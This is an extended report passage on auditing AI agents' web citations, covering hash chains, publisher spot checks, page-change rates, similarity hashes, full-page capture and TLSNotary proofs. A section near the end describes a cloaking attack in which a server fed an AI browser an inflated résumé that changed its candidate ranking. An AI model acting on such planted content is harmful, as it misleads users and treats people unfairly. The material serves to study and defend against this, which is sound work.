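All these conclusions assume that the software hashed what the server sent. A dishonest operator can write a false version of the water page with a lead level of 4, hash it and add the hash to the log. The chain will still verify, and the timestamp will be genuine. When the live page does not match the hash, the operator can claim that the utility changed it and produce the false page as a "copy" that matches the log. The encryption between a browser and a website does not prevent this, because it normally leaves no signature on the page that an outsider could check later.

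*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes recording hashes of agents' activity on a blockchain. It claims only that a hash proves a record's existence and integrity, not who wrote the record or whether it is true. Stone likewise acknowledges that an agent in control of its own log can build a fraudulent chain that is consistent from the start.

An outside timestamp limits when the operator can cheat. If the log receives a token every midnight, the operator has to forge the water page on the day of the reading, probably before anyone has questioned the figure. An operator who planned the deception might do that, but one covering up an ordinary mistake is much less likely to, because operators usually discover mistakes only when somebody complains. A promptly timestamped log is therefore fairly good evidence that the operator didn't invent an excuse afterwards, even if the checker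 doubts the operator's honesty.

The operator can also leave out pages the agent read. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. Checking the hash chain exposed none of them, whereas a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. A hash chain protects the entries it contains, but it cannot reveal an event that was never logged. For this reason, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its design goals. A checker who finds no entry for the water page can't conclude that the agent never opened it.

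Some gaps are accidental or result from how a product works. According to Agno's *AgentSystems Notary*, the documentation for a logging tool, the tool stores one summary of each run, with the user's input and the final answer but not the tool calls in between, so it would have no separate record of the water page. If the tool fails to write its record, the agent normally carries on, so an operator who needs complete logs has to watch for such failures separately.

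The obvious improvement is to have a separate program write the log. Sharif recommends this for agents above the lowest trust levels and suggests a gateway that carries all of an agent's traffic. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything, but this is doubtful if the same company runs both the agent and the gateway. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* points out that a log under the operator's control still requires trust in the operator, even if nobody can edit its entries unnoticed. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system that seals records of agent runs, similarly replaces trust in an editable log with trust in the software that captures the data, the key that signs it and the source of the timestamps.

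A developer who wants to know why their own agent reported the wrong lead level has no reason to suspect the log, so they gain little from chains or timestamps. But a customer or a court might have good reason to insist on both, and on a recorder that the operator does not control.

### Aegon's spot checks

Another approach is to obtain hashes from more than one party. Baskaran, Pherwani and Krishnan (2026), in *Aegon*, propose a system of this kind for publishers that license their pages to AI companies. A licensed reading goes through these steps:

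1. The AI company asks a broker, an intermediary between the two sides, for a licence to read a page. The broker issues it and records the transaction.
2. The AI company's software fetches the page from the publisher and reports a hash of what it received.
3. The publisher reports a hash of what it delivered.
4. For a sample of transactions, 5% by default, the broker fetches the page itself and compares its own hash with the other two.

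If all three hashes agree, the broker treats the transaction as verified. If an AI company logged an invented page, its hash would match the publisher's only if the publisher reported the same false hash, and the broker's copy would still differ in a spot check. The checks mainly target publishers that misreport what they serve, and repeated mismatches can lead to a publisher's suspension.

The chance that the broker samples at least one of n false reports is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. It passes 50% at 14 reports and 95% at 59, so a persistent cheat runs a considerable risk. Someone checking a particular citation benefits much less, because the chance that the broker examined that reading is only one in twenty.

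The method fails on dynamic pages, whose content varies from one visit to the next. The broker fetches the page separately, so it may receive different content than the AI company did, even when everyone is honest. Baskaran and colleagues let the broker turn off the checks for publishers with such pages. This avoids false alarms, but the pages that are hardest to reconstruct later then go unchecked.

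The publisher's and AI company's hashes should match even for a dynamic page, because both are computed from the same delivery. For agents on Android phones, the broker compares the phone's hash with the publisher's for every receipt it gets. The paper describes no routine comparison for agents that run on servers. A comparison there would work only if both sides hashed the same form of the page.

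Aegon requires everyone to trust the broker, and an AI company can still leave events out of its reports or copy pages outside the system. Aegon also covers only publishers that join, and a city water utility with a free public page has little reason to join. The paper proposes tests of the system but has no measurements yet.

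## How often a hash fails to match a page that still says the same

Any edit to the city's water page, even a new holiday notice, stops its hash from matching the one in the log. How often this happens to pages whose facts are unchanged depends on which parts of the page the software hashed and how long ago. Three studies have measured how often the hashes of web pages change, though none examined an AI agent's log.

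### Archived pages with changing hashes

The highest failure rate comes from archived pages, which nobody was editing. Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, loaded 16,627 pages from 17 public web archives 39 times each over 422 days (442 in the abstract). An archived page should stay as it was when it was captured, so all 39 hashes should have been the same. Instead, 88.45% of the pages produced at least two different hashes, and 16% of the whole sample produced a new one at every load.

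The software hashed each page's HTML, images, style sheets and scripts, along with details such as their addresses and the server's response codes, and combined everything into a single value. The average page had 42 embedded files, and a difference in any one of them changes the combined hash. If each of 42 files had an independent 1% chance of differing, about 34% of pages would get a new hash from one load to the next, close to the rate of about one-third that the researchers observed.

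The most common difference was in the set of files that loaded. One archived US Fish and Wildlife Service page has a script that picks one of three banner images at random, so two loads have only a one-in-three chance of showing the same banner. If an archive lacks an image from the right moment, it substitutes the copy closest in time, and it may switch to a closer one as its collection grows. In one case an image was missing on 17 November 2017 and present the next day, because the researchers' visit had prompted the Internet Archive to fetch it from the live web.

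Other differences came from software that altered pages on their way to the reader. The archive Perma.cc used a security service that disguises email addresses in the HTML differently each time, so any page with an email address got a new hash. Another archive, archive.is, linked to its own files under several domain names. Temporary errors, such as an image that arrived incomplete, also changed the hash.

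Hashes often changed even when the researchers left material out of them. The 88% figure already excludes the banners that archives add to pages and any files from the live web. Where possible, the researchers also used the original HTML and scripts instead of versions the archive had rewritten. They then tried hashing only the contents of the files, ignoring their addresses, headers and response codes, but the Internet Archive's pages still produced many new hashes at later loads. WebCite had the most stable pages, with 37% keeping a single hash, compared with 8% at the Internet Archive. Aturban and colleagues attribute this to WebCite saving little or no JavaScript, which also makes many of its pages display poorly.

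The 88% figure is a poor estimate of how often an agent's log would fail. An agent that hashes text ignores images and style sheets, and substituted files occur mainly in archives. Live pages do contain random content and disguised email addresses, but people also edit those pages. The finding matters most to someone checking a logged hash against a copy in a public archive. The researchers accept that ordinary hashing works for an archive's stored files, but most archives show the public only the displayed page.

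### Live pages over a week

*Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon, 2026) presents FreshCache, a system that stores answers to web searches and reuses them for as long as they are likely to be correct. To find out how quickly pages change, Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon ran 8,072 searches, opened the top results and removed menus and similar material from each page. They then hashed the remaining main content, which is closer to what an agent reads. They repeated this after about 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and 7 days.

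The hash differed for 477 pages after one hour, 699 after a day and 1,195 after a week. The paper doesn't give the total number of pages, so these counts can't be converted into percentages of the sample. The count after one hour was already 40% of the count after a week. If every page changed at random with a half-life of three hours, the first hour would account for only about 20% of the week's changes, and for less if the half-life were longer. The sample therefore probably contained some pages that differ almost every time they load, whose hashes are useless from the start, and others that change only occasionally, whose hashes may remain useful for weeks.

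Many of the changes had no effect on the facts. The researchers gave a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 396 pairs of a search query and a page whose hash had changed within 24 hours. They asked it whether the change would make the stored answer wrong, and it said yes for 136 pairs, or 34.3%. The rate depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Changed pages judged | Change affected the answer |
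|---|---|---|
| Timeless (history, definitions) | 22 | 4.5% |
| Slow (company and policy facts) | 53 | 20.8% |
| Medium (finance, news) | 104 | 20.2% |
| Fast (live scores, prices) | 126 | 33.3% |
| Real time (weather, traffic) | 91 | 67.0% |

The real-time questions raise the overall rate considerably. They made up less than 1% of the searches but 23% of the judged pairs, and without them the rate would be about 25%. The rate is 16% for timeless and slow questions together, which are probably the most similar to the water page, but that figure is based on only 75 pairs.

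In a separate test on 250 queries, the researchers compared answers generated from the original pages with answers generated from the same pages a day later. Only 17.2% of the detected changes led to a wrong answer. That would fit 11 errors among 64 changes, so the sample was probably small. The test also measured whether answers stayed correct rather than whether pages still said the same, and an answer that draws on several pages can remain correct when one of them changes.

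Neither test measured whether a particular cited passage had survived. If a page lost the sentence with the lead level, the answer could still be correct because another source gave it. A change elsewhere on the page could also affect the answer even if that sentence remained. Still, both results suggest that most mismatches within a day of the reading are unrelated to the fact the agent reported.

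### Pages that answer engines cite

Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, hashed pages that AI systems had cited. He asked Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Google's Gemini the same 200 questions on each of three topics (bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear) once a day for nine days. The systems' choice of sources varied a lot from day to day. To rule out changes to the pages as the cause, he saved the HTML of the cited pages, extracted the text with the program Trafilatura and compared its SHA-256 hash with the previous day's.

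For the five most cited domains on each topic and system, the text usually stayed the same from one day to the next. But some domains changed every day, most prominently runnersworld.com in Perplexity's answers about running gear. Sielinski suggests that the server inserted access times, session codes or advertisements that differed at each visit, but he did not test this. His explanation would fit hashes of raw HTML better than hashes of extracted text, because an extractor should normally remove session codes and advertisements.

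The counting rule may explain part of the result. The study counts a domain as changed if even one of its cited pages has a new hash. If a domain has 50 cited pages and each has a 5% chance of changing on a given day, the domain will count as changed on 92% of days. The running site was Perplexity's most cited source on the topic, so it probably had many pages in the comparison, and most of them could have been stable.

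The study shows that hashes of extracted text can stay the same for days on heavily cited commercial sites, where one might expect constant small changes. It covers only pages that the software could open, and it does not report what percentage of them were unchanged.

### How long a hash keeps matching

Mansoor and colleagues also fitted a simple model of how quickly pages change. If pages change at a constant average rate, the chance that a page still matches its logged hash is

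P(match) = 2^(−t/h),

where t is the time since the agent read the page and h is the half-life, the time after which half of the pages no longer match. Mansoor and colleagues estimate a half-life of 22 days for pages that answer timeless questions and 16 days for slow ones. After a week, the chance of a match for a timeless page is 2^(−7/22), or about 80%.

| Kind of question | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days | 180 days |
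|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless (h = 22 days) | 97% | 80% | 39% | 0.3% |
| Slow (h = 16 days) | 96% | 74% | 27% | 0.04% |

The two rows are surprisingly close. Pages that answer timeless questions still get new links, comments and layouts, even if the answers stay the same.

If an agent misreported 100 timeless pages, a checker who re-fetched them after a week could attribute about 80 of the errors to the agent or its software, because the hashes would still match. After a month, the number would fall to 39. After six months, the delay in the water page example, the log would be nearly useless for attributing errors.

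The values for 30 and 180 days are extrapolations, because the researchers followed the pages for only a week. Extrapolation increased errors in their own tests. When they estimated the rates from the first hour alone and applied them to the 24-hour data, FreshCache served outdated results 3.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% when they fitted and tested on the same data. They explain that a single rate can't describe both rapid, trivial changes and slow editing. Pages that rarely change would keep matching long after the formula's predicted match rate has fallen to zero, so the six-month figures are probably too low for them.

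The half-lives may also be too short. The paper gives 3 hours for fast questions, which would mean nearly all the pages for those questions changed within a day. About 1,700 fast queries had at least one page in the data, yet the paper counts only 699 changed pages across all kinds of question. Queries can share pages, which may explain some of the gap, but the fitted rates seem high for the number of changes observed.

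The formula also underestimates how often hashes fail for other reasons. Before fitting it, the researchers filtered out volatile domains whose pages seemed to change for purely technical reasons. An agent's log would include such domains, and their hashes would fail almost immediately. The formula also assumes that the page still exists. *The Impact of Main Content Extraction on Near-Duplicate Detection* (Fröbe, Hagen and colleagues, 2021) cites an older study in which only 40% of pages were still accessible after a year.

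*Is This a Good Title?* (2010), a paper on finding lost web pages, provides one rough check on the extrapolation. It cites a study in which about 65% of 55,000 pages changed in some way over five weeks. The formula predicts that 67% of timeless pages and 78% of slow ones will no longer match after the same period. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the study is more than 15 years old and covered a different mix of pages. Still, it suggests that 30-day match rates of roughly a quarter to two-fifths are plausible.

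### Asking the server whether a page has changed

A checker can sometimes ask the server whether a page has changed instead of comparing hashes. Many servers send a version label, called an ETag, or a last-modified date with a page. If the agent's software stores either one, a checker can later make a conditional request, which asks for the page only if it has changed. The server should reply with code 304 ("not modified") or the full page. The label would add only a short string to each log entry.

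In practice, few servers answer "not modified". Mansoor and colleagues tried 149 addresses and found a label or date for 53. Only six of those 53 servers (11.3%) gave that answer. The others ignored the condition and sent the full page with the normal success code, so receiving a full page is not evidence that anything changed.

A "not modified" reply is more informative, but the checker has to trust the server to report correctly whether its page has changed. Neither the reply nor a hash of the HTML reflects changes to figures that a script loads from another file.

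### Hashing only the extracted text

The simplest way to get more matches is to leave the changeable parts of a page out of the hash. If the software hashes only the extracted main text, a new menu or advertisement should not change the hash. But a match then depends on the extractor finding the main text consistently.

Fröbe and colleagues tested this on 186,819 pairs of web pages that should have had the same content, because each pair named the same address as its main version. They extracted the text with five programs. One kept all the text on a page, and the others tried to keep only the main content. The researchers then compared the two texts in each pair by their overlapping eight-word sequences:

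| Program | Same text | No text in common |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | about 16% | under 0.4% |
| Justext | about 16% | under 0.4% |
| Jericho | about 16% | under 0.4% |
| Trafilatura | 39% | 27% |
| Boilerpipe | 55% | 26% |

Boilerpipe more than tripled the share of pairs with the same text, but for about a quarter of the pairs it returned two texts with no sequences in common. Fröbe and colleagues point out that an invisible change in a page's HTML can make an extractor select a different part of the page. In highly similar pages with very different extracts, they often found that the extractor had chosen the wrong part. Trafilatura, which Sielinski used, made the most errors of this kind, so an inconsistent extractor could also explain why the running site appeared to change every day.

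These percentages describe pairs of pages at different addresses, so they don't show how often a page would match itself a month later. They do show two ways extraction can fail. Trafilatura and Boilerpipe missed true matches, and they sometimes produced the same text from pages a human reviewer considered different. If an extractor drops tables, the hash of the water page's text will stay the same when the lead level in a table changes from 4 to 7. The checker must therefore confirm that the extracted text includes the cited passage.

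A checker has to rerun the same version of the extractor, which becomes a problem as programs are updated. If a new release treats line breaks in lists differently, the hash of every page with a list will change, even if the pages haven't. The log should therefore record the extractor's name, version and settings, and the operator should keep a working copy of the program. A hash of the program, like the one in Stone's AIVS-Micro record, lets a checker confirm that they have the right copy. Logging the hash of the raw response is also worthwhile, because it adds only 32 bytes and doesn't depend on the extractor.

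### Removing what varies

Normalisation applies fixed rules to the text before hashing it. Harmless rules include collapsing repeated spaces and using one standard encoding for accented letters. Others can remove visit counters, session codes or the current date. Each rule prevents some trivial mismatches but hides any real change of the same kind. Deleting every number would stop a visit counter from changing the hash, but it would also hide a change in a reported lead level from 4 to 7.

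Rules designed for search engines can be particularly risky for checking citations. Before comparing texts, Fröbe and colleagues converted words to lower case, reduced them to their stems and removed the common words on a standard English list, which includes "not". This makes "the water is safe" and "the water is not safe" identical. That matters little for finding duplicate search results, but a citation checker using the same rules could report a reversed statement as unchanged.

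An operator can avoid writing rules for each site by loading the page more than once and discarding whatever differs. *UA-Radar* (2023), a study of how websites respond to different browsers, loads every page twice to filter out dynamic content. An agent's software could hash only the lines that appear in both loads, and a checker could later do the same.

Loading a page twice may not be enough to filter out content that varies. Suppose a page shows one of three announcements at random. If the operator and the checker each load it once, their hashes match one-third of the time. If each loads it twice and drops the lines that differ, the hashes still match only 48% of the time, because two loads often show the same announcement. With five loads each, they match about 98% of the time, but this takes many more requests for every page the agent reads, and some sites would block them. The method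 also removes the cited passage if it varies between loads, as a live price might.

For archived pages with a few possible states, Aturban and colleagues instead suggest storing a hash for each state. The page with three banners would need three hashes. The hashes still cover the whole page, but the number of states multiplies quickly. A page with three independent elements, each with three versions, needs 27 hashes, and the approach fails for a page that changes at every load.

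### Similarity hashes

Unlike a SHA-256 hash, a similarity hash stays nearly the same when the text changes a little, so a checker can use it to estimate the size of a change. SimHash, a common method, works as follows:

1. Software splits the text into short overlapping pieces, such as every run of three words.
2. It computes an ordinary hash of each piece, often 64 bits long.
3. For each of the 64 positions, it counts whether more pieces have a 1 or a 0 there.
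4. The majority in each position becomes that bit of the final value.

If a page has only three pieces, with four-bit hashes of 1011, 1001 and 0011, taking the majority value at each bit position gives 1011. If an edit replaces the third piece with one whose hash is 0110, the result is still 1011, because the other two pieces agree on both bits that changed.

The checker compares two pages by counting the bits that differ between their hashes. Fröbe and colleagues describe software that treats two pages as near-duplicates if at most 3 of 64 bits differ. *Institutional Books* (2026), which describes a system for cleaning up text from scanned books, uses 128 bits and a limit of 6. It also ignores very repetitive sequences of characters, because early tests showed that they could dominate the result, and it doesn't compare pages with fewer than 50 characters. Repetitive sequences could also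 dominate the result for a web page that is mostly a table of similar entries.

SimHash is useful because it is insensitive to small changes, but for the same reason it can't settle the question of the lead level. On a 500-word page, changing the 4 to a 7 alters three of the 498 three-word pieces and, on average, about two of the 64 bits. That is within the usual limit, so the software would probably classify the two versions as near-duplicates. A new year in the copyright notice would have about the same effect, so a checker could learn from SimHash that the page had changed only slightly, but not whether the lead level had changed.

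These methods are mostly used for a different purpose. *Privacy at Scale* (2020), for example, removed menus and similar material from 1.1 million web pages with privacy policies, then used 64-bit SimHash values to find near-duplicates within each website and discarded them because they added no information to the collection. But if a company starts keeping customers' data for 90 days instead of 30, the two versions of its policy are also near-duplicates, and an agent's claim may be true of only one of them.

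A shorter value also loses more detail. According to *Multi-reference Cosine* (2018), comparing documents by 64-bit values is less accurate than using more of their text. MinHash, the main alternative to SimHash, needs 24 bytes for similar results where SimHash needs 8, according to *Cloaker Catcher* (2017). *Is This a Good Title?* reports that an evaluation of two similarity methods found them effective for pages on different sites but not for pages on the same site. This is probably because pages on one site share so much standard text that different articles look alike. A checker who re-fetches an address always compares pages from the same site, so it would be sensible to remove that text first.

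SimHash also offers little protection against fraud. Small edits often leave its value unchanged, so someone could try different wordings until a false page produced the logged value. A log that uses a similarity hash should therefore keep the SHA-256 hash as well.

An operator could log a SHA-256 hash of the raw response, another of the extracted text and a 64-bit SimHash, a total of 72 bytes per page. If the raw hashes differ but the text hashes match, the checker can ignore changes outside the extracted text. If both differ and the SimHash values are close, most of the text has probably survived. Values far apart suggest a rewritten page, an error message or a failed extraction. To find out whether a small edit changed the lead level, the checker would need a separate hash for each paragraph or a copy of the passage.

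## Keeping the whole page

If the operator kept a copy of the water page as the agent received it, a checker can look up the lead level there, even if the city has since rewritten or deleted the page. The copy can take several forms, each of which omits something.

### Forms of full capture

| Form | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw response in a WARC file | The exact bytes and their headers | Anything the software did not download, and the page's appearance |
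| Single-file rendered page | The text and images on display after the scripts ran | The original bytes and much of the page's behaviour |
| Screenshot | The layout, including which label stood beside which figure | Text outside the picture or inside closed sections |
| Extracted text | The words, in a form that is easy to search | Layout, images and whatever the extractor dropped |

Web archives usually use the WARC (Web ARChive) format. A WARC file is a series of records, typically one for each request the software sent and one for each response it received. The records include the address, the time and often a hash. The file also keeps the headers, the lines of technical information that come before the content of a response.

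Headers can determine whether an agent reads a page. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, tested commercial AI search services by planting unguessable codes in web pages and asking the services to repeat them. They sent OpenAI's service the same 2-kilobyte text with five format labels in the header. It returned the codes when the text was labelled HTML or plain text, but reported an unsupported format when it was labelled Markdown, XML or CSV. A checker who had only the text would see a readable page and might wonder why the agent had failed to read it.

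A WARC file contains only what the software downloaded, so it may lack a lead figure that the page loads with a script. A single-file copy avoids this problem for agents that use a browser. The program SingleFile saves a page after its scripts have run and embeds the images and styles in one HTML document. Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026) used such copies in *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* to test agents that look for accessibility problems. They caution that a saved page may not reproduce logins, requests to other servers, timers or changes of state. A copy of the water page would therefore contain the lead figure displayed when it was saved, but its date menu might no longer load the other years. The researchers also had to drop 44 of their 294 test cases because one publisher had changed its website before they could save the pages.

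A screenshot is good evidence of whether the 4 appeared under "average" or "highest", if the number is visible in it. Some agents work from screenshots, and for them it also shows the page in the form the model received.

For an agent that reads HTML, the raw response is usually the best single copy to keep, because a checker can extract the text from it again with a better program but cannot reconstruct the HTML from extracted text. For an agent that operates a browser, a rendered copy of each page state is more useful.

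### What a complete copy settles

A full copy shows whether the water page gave a 4 or a 7 when the agent read it, so a checker can tell whether the agent misreported the figure or the page changed. The checker doesn't need the live page's hash to match the logged one, so the check still works if the site has since added a holiday notice.

The checker can also search the copy for the cited passage and judge from the surrounding headings whether the passage supports the claim. They can compare the copy with the live page to see exactly what changed. The copy is weaker evidence that the agent read the page, because the request and response records show only that the operator's software fetched it.

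The checker in the earlier example could explain about 60 of the 145 failed citations with a hash-only log, and all 145 with a complete copy of every page, as long as the copies match what the agent received.

### Why the copy should come from the agent's own fetch

An operator could have a second program copy each page shortly after the agent reads it, much as the evaluators in *Mind2Web 2* saved cited pages on a later visit. But the copy may differ from what the agent read, because two visitors can receive different content from the same address, even minutes apart.

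Neither a simple downloader nor an automated browser is a dependable substitute for the other. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested 7,293 pages with both programs, running them from the same place and identifying both as the same version of Chrome. Servers refused or rate-limited the downloader for 21.5% of the pages, but the browser received the normal success code for 43.5% of those. The browser failed to obtain the main content of 6.5% of the pages where the downloader had obtained it, often because the page did not load properly or the server blocked the browser.

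Location and logins also affect what a copying program can save. Some servers block visitors from certain countries. Columbia Journalism Review reports that an AI browser can read a subscriber-only article once its user has logged in, whereas a separate program without the login would probably save only an invitation to subscribe.

The format an agent requests can also change the page. In February 2026, Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for many sites, launched a feature that converts pages from HTML to Markdown when an agent asks for that format (*Introducing Markdown for Agents*, 2026). According to Cloudflare's documentation, *Markdown for Agents*, the conversion removes page headers, footers and navigation. If the city explained in a footer that 4 was the annual average, a person would see the explanation, but an agent that requested Markdown would not. The conversion also removes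 the version label and last-modified date, so a checker can't use them later to find out whether the page has changed.

Some site owners give AI agents different wording as well. Adobe's *Optimize at Edge* documents a product that changes the HTML it sends to AI agents, adding AI-written summaries and answers to common questions or rewriting complex passages in simpler language. Human visitors still get the original page. Adobe denies that this is cloaking, which *A Whole New World* (2025) defines as serving different content based on the visitor's identity. It argues that the product only reorganises or summarises information already available to human visitors. Adobe also pauses the added summaries for human review when the original page changes.

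A citation checker needs to find the quoted passage, even if Adobe is right that both versions of a page contain the same facts. Suppose the city's page for people lists twelve monthly lead readings, and the version for agents adds "Lead averaged 4 micrograms per litre this year." The agent could quote that sentence word for word, but a checker who opened the page in a browser would not find it. A saved copy of the page the agent fetched would contain it.

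A server can also send AI agents a different page to deceive them. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes a test with five fictional job candidates, each with a résumé on a separate web page. For one candidate, Natalie Carter, the server sent AI agents a version with grander titles and extra leadership claims. Atlas ranked her first, with 88 points out of 100. When the researchers gave the same model the résumés that people would see, she came last with 26, while the other four scores stayed the same.

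SPLX is a security company with an interest in publicising such attacks, and it reports only one ranking for each version, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The method is simple because a server can recognise many agents by the name their software sends. A checker who opened Carter's page in a browser would see the ordinary résumé and wrongly conclude that the agent had invented her achievements. None of these sources measures how many websites treat AI agents differently.

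Many operators can't capture the agent's own fetch because a search service fetches pages for them. Chen and colleagues found that the services of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse stored pages across customers, so the model may read a page that the service fetched for someone else. When they asked about 90 homepages that change often, 65% of Anthropic's answers came from a copy more than an hour old, and 7% came from a copy more than a week old. xAI's service sent a median of six overlapping requests per question, from addresses across more than a thousand networks. If a server varied its page by location, those requests could return several versions, and the operator would not know which one the model had used.

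In these tests, only Anthropic's tool reported when it had retrieved a page. Some chatbots may not visit the cited site. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) finds that many seem to take their content from search engine results. With such services, an operator should save whatever text the service returns and label any separate download as a later copy.

### What reached the model

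Even a perfect copy from the agent's own fetch may contain far more than the model read. *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the software company Snowflake in which up to 16 agents research one question together. When an agent fetches a page, software splits the text into pieces, scores each piece for its relevance to the task and passes on only the selected ones. On average, this cut the fetched text from 6.2 million characters per question to 326,000, so the models received about 5% of it.

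The paper also reports an average of 53 page requests per question. If the text were spread evenly across them, each request would fetch roughly 117,000 characters and pass on 6,000 to the model. If the selection left out the heading above the lead figure, a checker with only the complete copy would wrongly conclude that the model had received the heading and not used it.

The operator can prevent this mistake by saving the delivered text along with the full copy. For ArcticSwarm, this would add only about 5% to the saved text. The operator could instead record the position of each selected piece, for example characters 41,200 to 43,900. Positions take less space, but they work only with the exact same extracted text, so the operator would also have to keep that text or the extractor that produced it. A hash of the delivered text would let the checker confirm that they had reconstructed it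 correctly.

ArcticSwarm's agents also lose information after reading a page. When an agent's working text gets too long, software replaces its history with a structured summary. This happened 569 times over 1,266 questions. The agents post their findings to a shared board, and a coordinating agent, which never searches the web, uses those posts to decide on the final answer. One agent might correctly read "average 4, highest 7" and post only "lead: 4". To trace the error, the checker would need the summaries and posts as well as the delivered text.

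Commercial search services leave out content too, usually without telling the operator. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's service downloaded entire pages of 1 and 2 megabytes but used only the first half megabyte. None of the OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI services returned codes from data blocks inside script tags, even when the codes were in plain text. A raw copy of the water page could therefore include the lead level in such a block even though the model never received it.

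The timing of a fetch can also mislead a checker. After Chen and colleagues changed a test page, OpenAI's service eventually downloaded the new version, but about 60% of its later answers still gave the old content. If the city's server log recorded the service fetching the page just after a correction, the checker might assume that the model had received the corrected figure. The checker could find out whether it had by reading the text delivered to the model.

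### Proving that a copy is genuine

An operator can open a saved page in a text editor and change a 7 to a 4. A screenshot is no safer, because anyone can edit the displayed page with the browser's developer tools before taking it. The copy therefore needs a hash that the operator can't change later, such as one in a hash chain with an outside timestamp, though this doesn't rule out a page falsified before it was hashed.

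**Signed captures.** The capturing software can sign the copy's hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed this exact copy. If the operator holds the private key, the signature makes it harder for them to disown the copy later but doesn't stop them from signing a forgery.

A signature is more useful if a separate company runs the capturing software and keeps the key, because the operator would then need that company's help to forge a page. The checker must trust the company to record pages honestly and protect its key, and must be able to confirm that the key belongs to the company. An outside timestamp is still useful, because someone who stole the key could otherwise sign false copies with old dates.

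The operator can ask a public archive, such as the Wayback Machine, to save the water page as soon as the agent reads it. The archive fetches the page itself and keeps its own copy, which the operator cannot edit. If the archived page from that day shows a 7 and no 4, the operator will have difficulty defending a report of 4.

Comparing the operator's copy with an archive's assumes that the archive is honest and secure, and that it received the same page as the agent. The archive visits from a different address, without the user's login, and under a different software name, so it might miss a version for subscribers or AI agents. Some sites block it. A difference between the two copies is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove forgery. The archive's copy also does not show that the agent read the page.

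Uploading the operator's own WARC file to an archive is a much weaker check. The archive can confirm when it received the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it can't independently confirm what the city's server sent.

**Proofs from the encrypted connection.** When software connects to a secure website, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and the two sides agree on secret keys. These keys protect the page in transit, but because both sides hold them, the software could later use them to fabricate a response. TLSNotary, an open-source protocol named after TLS, the usual encryption for websites, prevents this by bringing in another party, called a notary:

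1. The agent's software and the notary each hold part of the secret keys, and neither part is enough alone.
2. They carry out a joint cryptographic calculation to encrypt the request and process the response. The notary doesn't see the page's text.
3. The agent's software commits to the response it received, which means that it can't substitute another one later. It does this before it could obtain the complete keys needed for a forgery.
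4. The notary signs a record of the session that includes the commitment.
5. The operator later reveals all or part of the page, and the checker verifies it against the signed record and the server's certificate.

The proof adds evidence that the text came from a server with a valid certificate for the city's website. The city doesn't have to install anything or otherwise cooperate. The operator can reveal the lead level while hiding private details such as a login code, so the method also works for pages that a public archive can't reach.

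The checker must trust that the notary did not collude with the operator, because together they would have the complete keys and could forge any page. A record from a notary run by the operator is therefore very weak evidence. The joint calculation also takes much more time and data than an ordinary download. An operator might use it for a few important pages, but probably not for the hundreds that an agent can open in one run.

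A TLSNotary proof covers only the connection the notary took part in. ArcticSwarm's page-reading tool tries Jina Reader first, then a search company's stored copy, and requests the page directly only if both fail. A proof for the connection to Jina would show what Jina sent, not what the city sent. If a delivery network such as Cloudflare handles the encrypted connection for the city and alters the page, the proof covers the altered version. That version may be exactly what the agent received, but the city's staff may never have seen it.

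For the water page, an archive's copy is probably most practical, because the page is public and the city has little reason to show the archive something different. For an account page or a subscriber-only article, a signed capture by an outside company or a TLSNotary proof would be more suitable. None of these methods shows which part of a page the operator's software passed to the model, so that text always needs separate evidence.

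### When the capture fails

A server can return the normal success code, 200, with a page that contains none of the content the agent wanted. Zhang used a language model to classify the pages his simple downloader received with that code, and estimates that 20.9% were unusable. Many were shells, which have a site's menus but not the article or product information that scripts would add. A shell of the water page might contain the city's logo and menu but no lead level. Other unusable pages contained bot tests, refusals or error messages, or were incomplete.

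The true share may be somewhat lower. On one part of the data, the automatic labels gave a share of 25.5%, but another AI system reviewed a sample, with a human check of 60 pages, and this lowered the estimate to 20.0%. All requests came from one location, and blocking depends heavily on the visitor's address and software.

A failed capture can still be useful if it came from the agent's own fetch. If the copy contains only a refusal and the agent retrieved nothing else from the page, any figure it attributes to that page must have come from elsewhere. Columbia Journalism Review found that Atlas could reconstruct a blocked PCMag article from other sources. If a report cited the blocked article for such a reconstruction, the capture would show that the agent had not got the information from that page.

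If a separate program tried to copy the page and failed, the checker can infer little about what the agent received. Suppose that, in the example with 145 failed citations, a fifth of the copies lacked the main content. The checker could then explain only about 116 of the failures, even if every other copy matched the agent's page.

The operator can detect many failures with simple checks. Zhang's best combination flags a response in any of these cases:

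- It has fewer than 930 characters of visible text.
- A request for a specific page ended up at the site's homepage.
- It closely resembles what the site returns for a made-up address.

These checks found 86% of the unusable responses in the reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. The detection rate was 79% without the made-up addresses Zhang had included as tests. The checks mostly missed shells with long menus or legal notices, and they would also flag a complete but very short page.

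Software can then open the flagged pages in a browser. In a simulation on Zhang's data, opening only those pages in a browser obtained usable content for 81.4% of pages and took an average of 5.8 seconds per page. Opening every page in a browser succeeded for 80.3% and took 20.6 seconds. If the agent read only the failed download, the operator should keep that version too and label the browser's copy as a second attempt. Otherwise, someone reading the record could think the agent had seen a lead level it never received.

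A service can also keep reporting an error after the page has been fixed. Chen and colleagues repaired test pages that had returned errors and found that Anthropic's service still reported the errors up to about 11 hours later, without trying the pages again. An agent could therefore accurately report that its tool couldn't open the water page while a separate copy from the same hour showed the page working normally.

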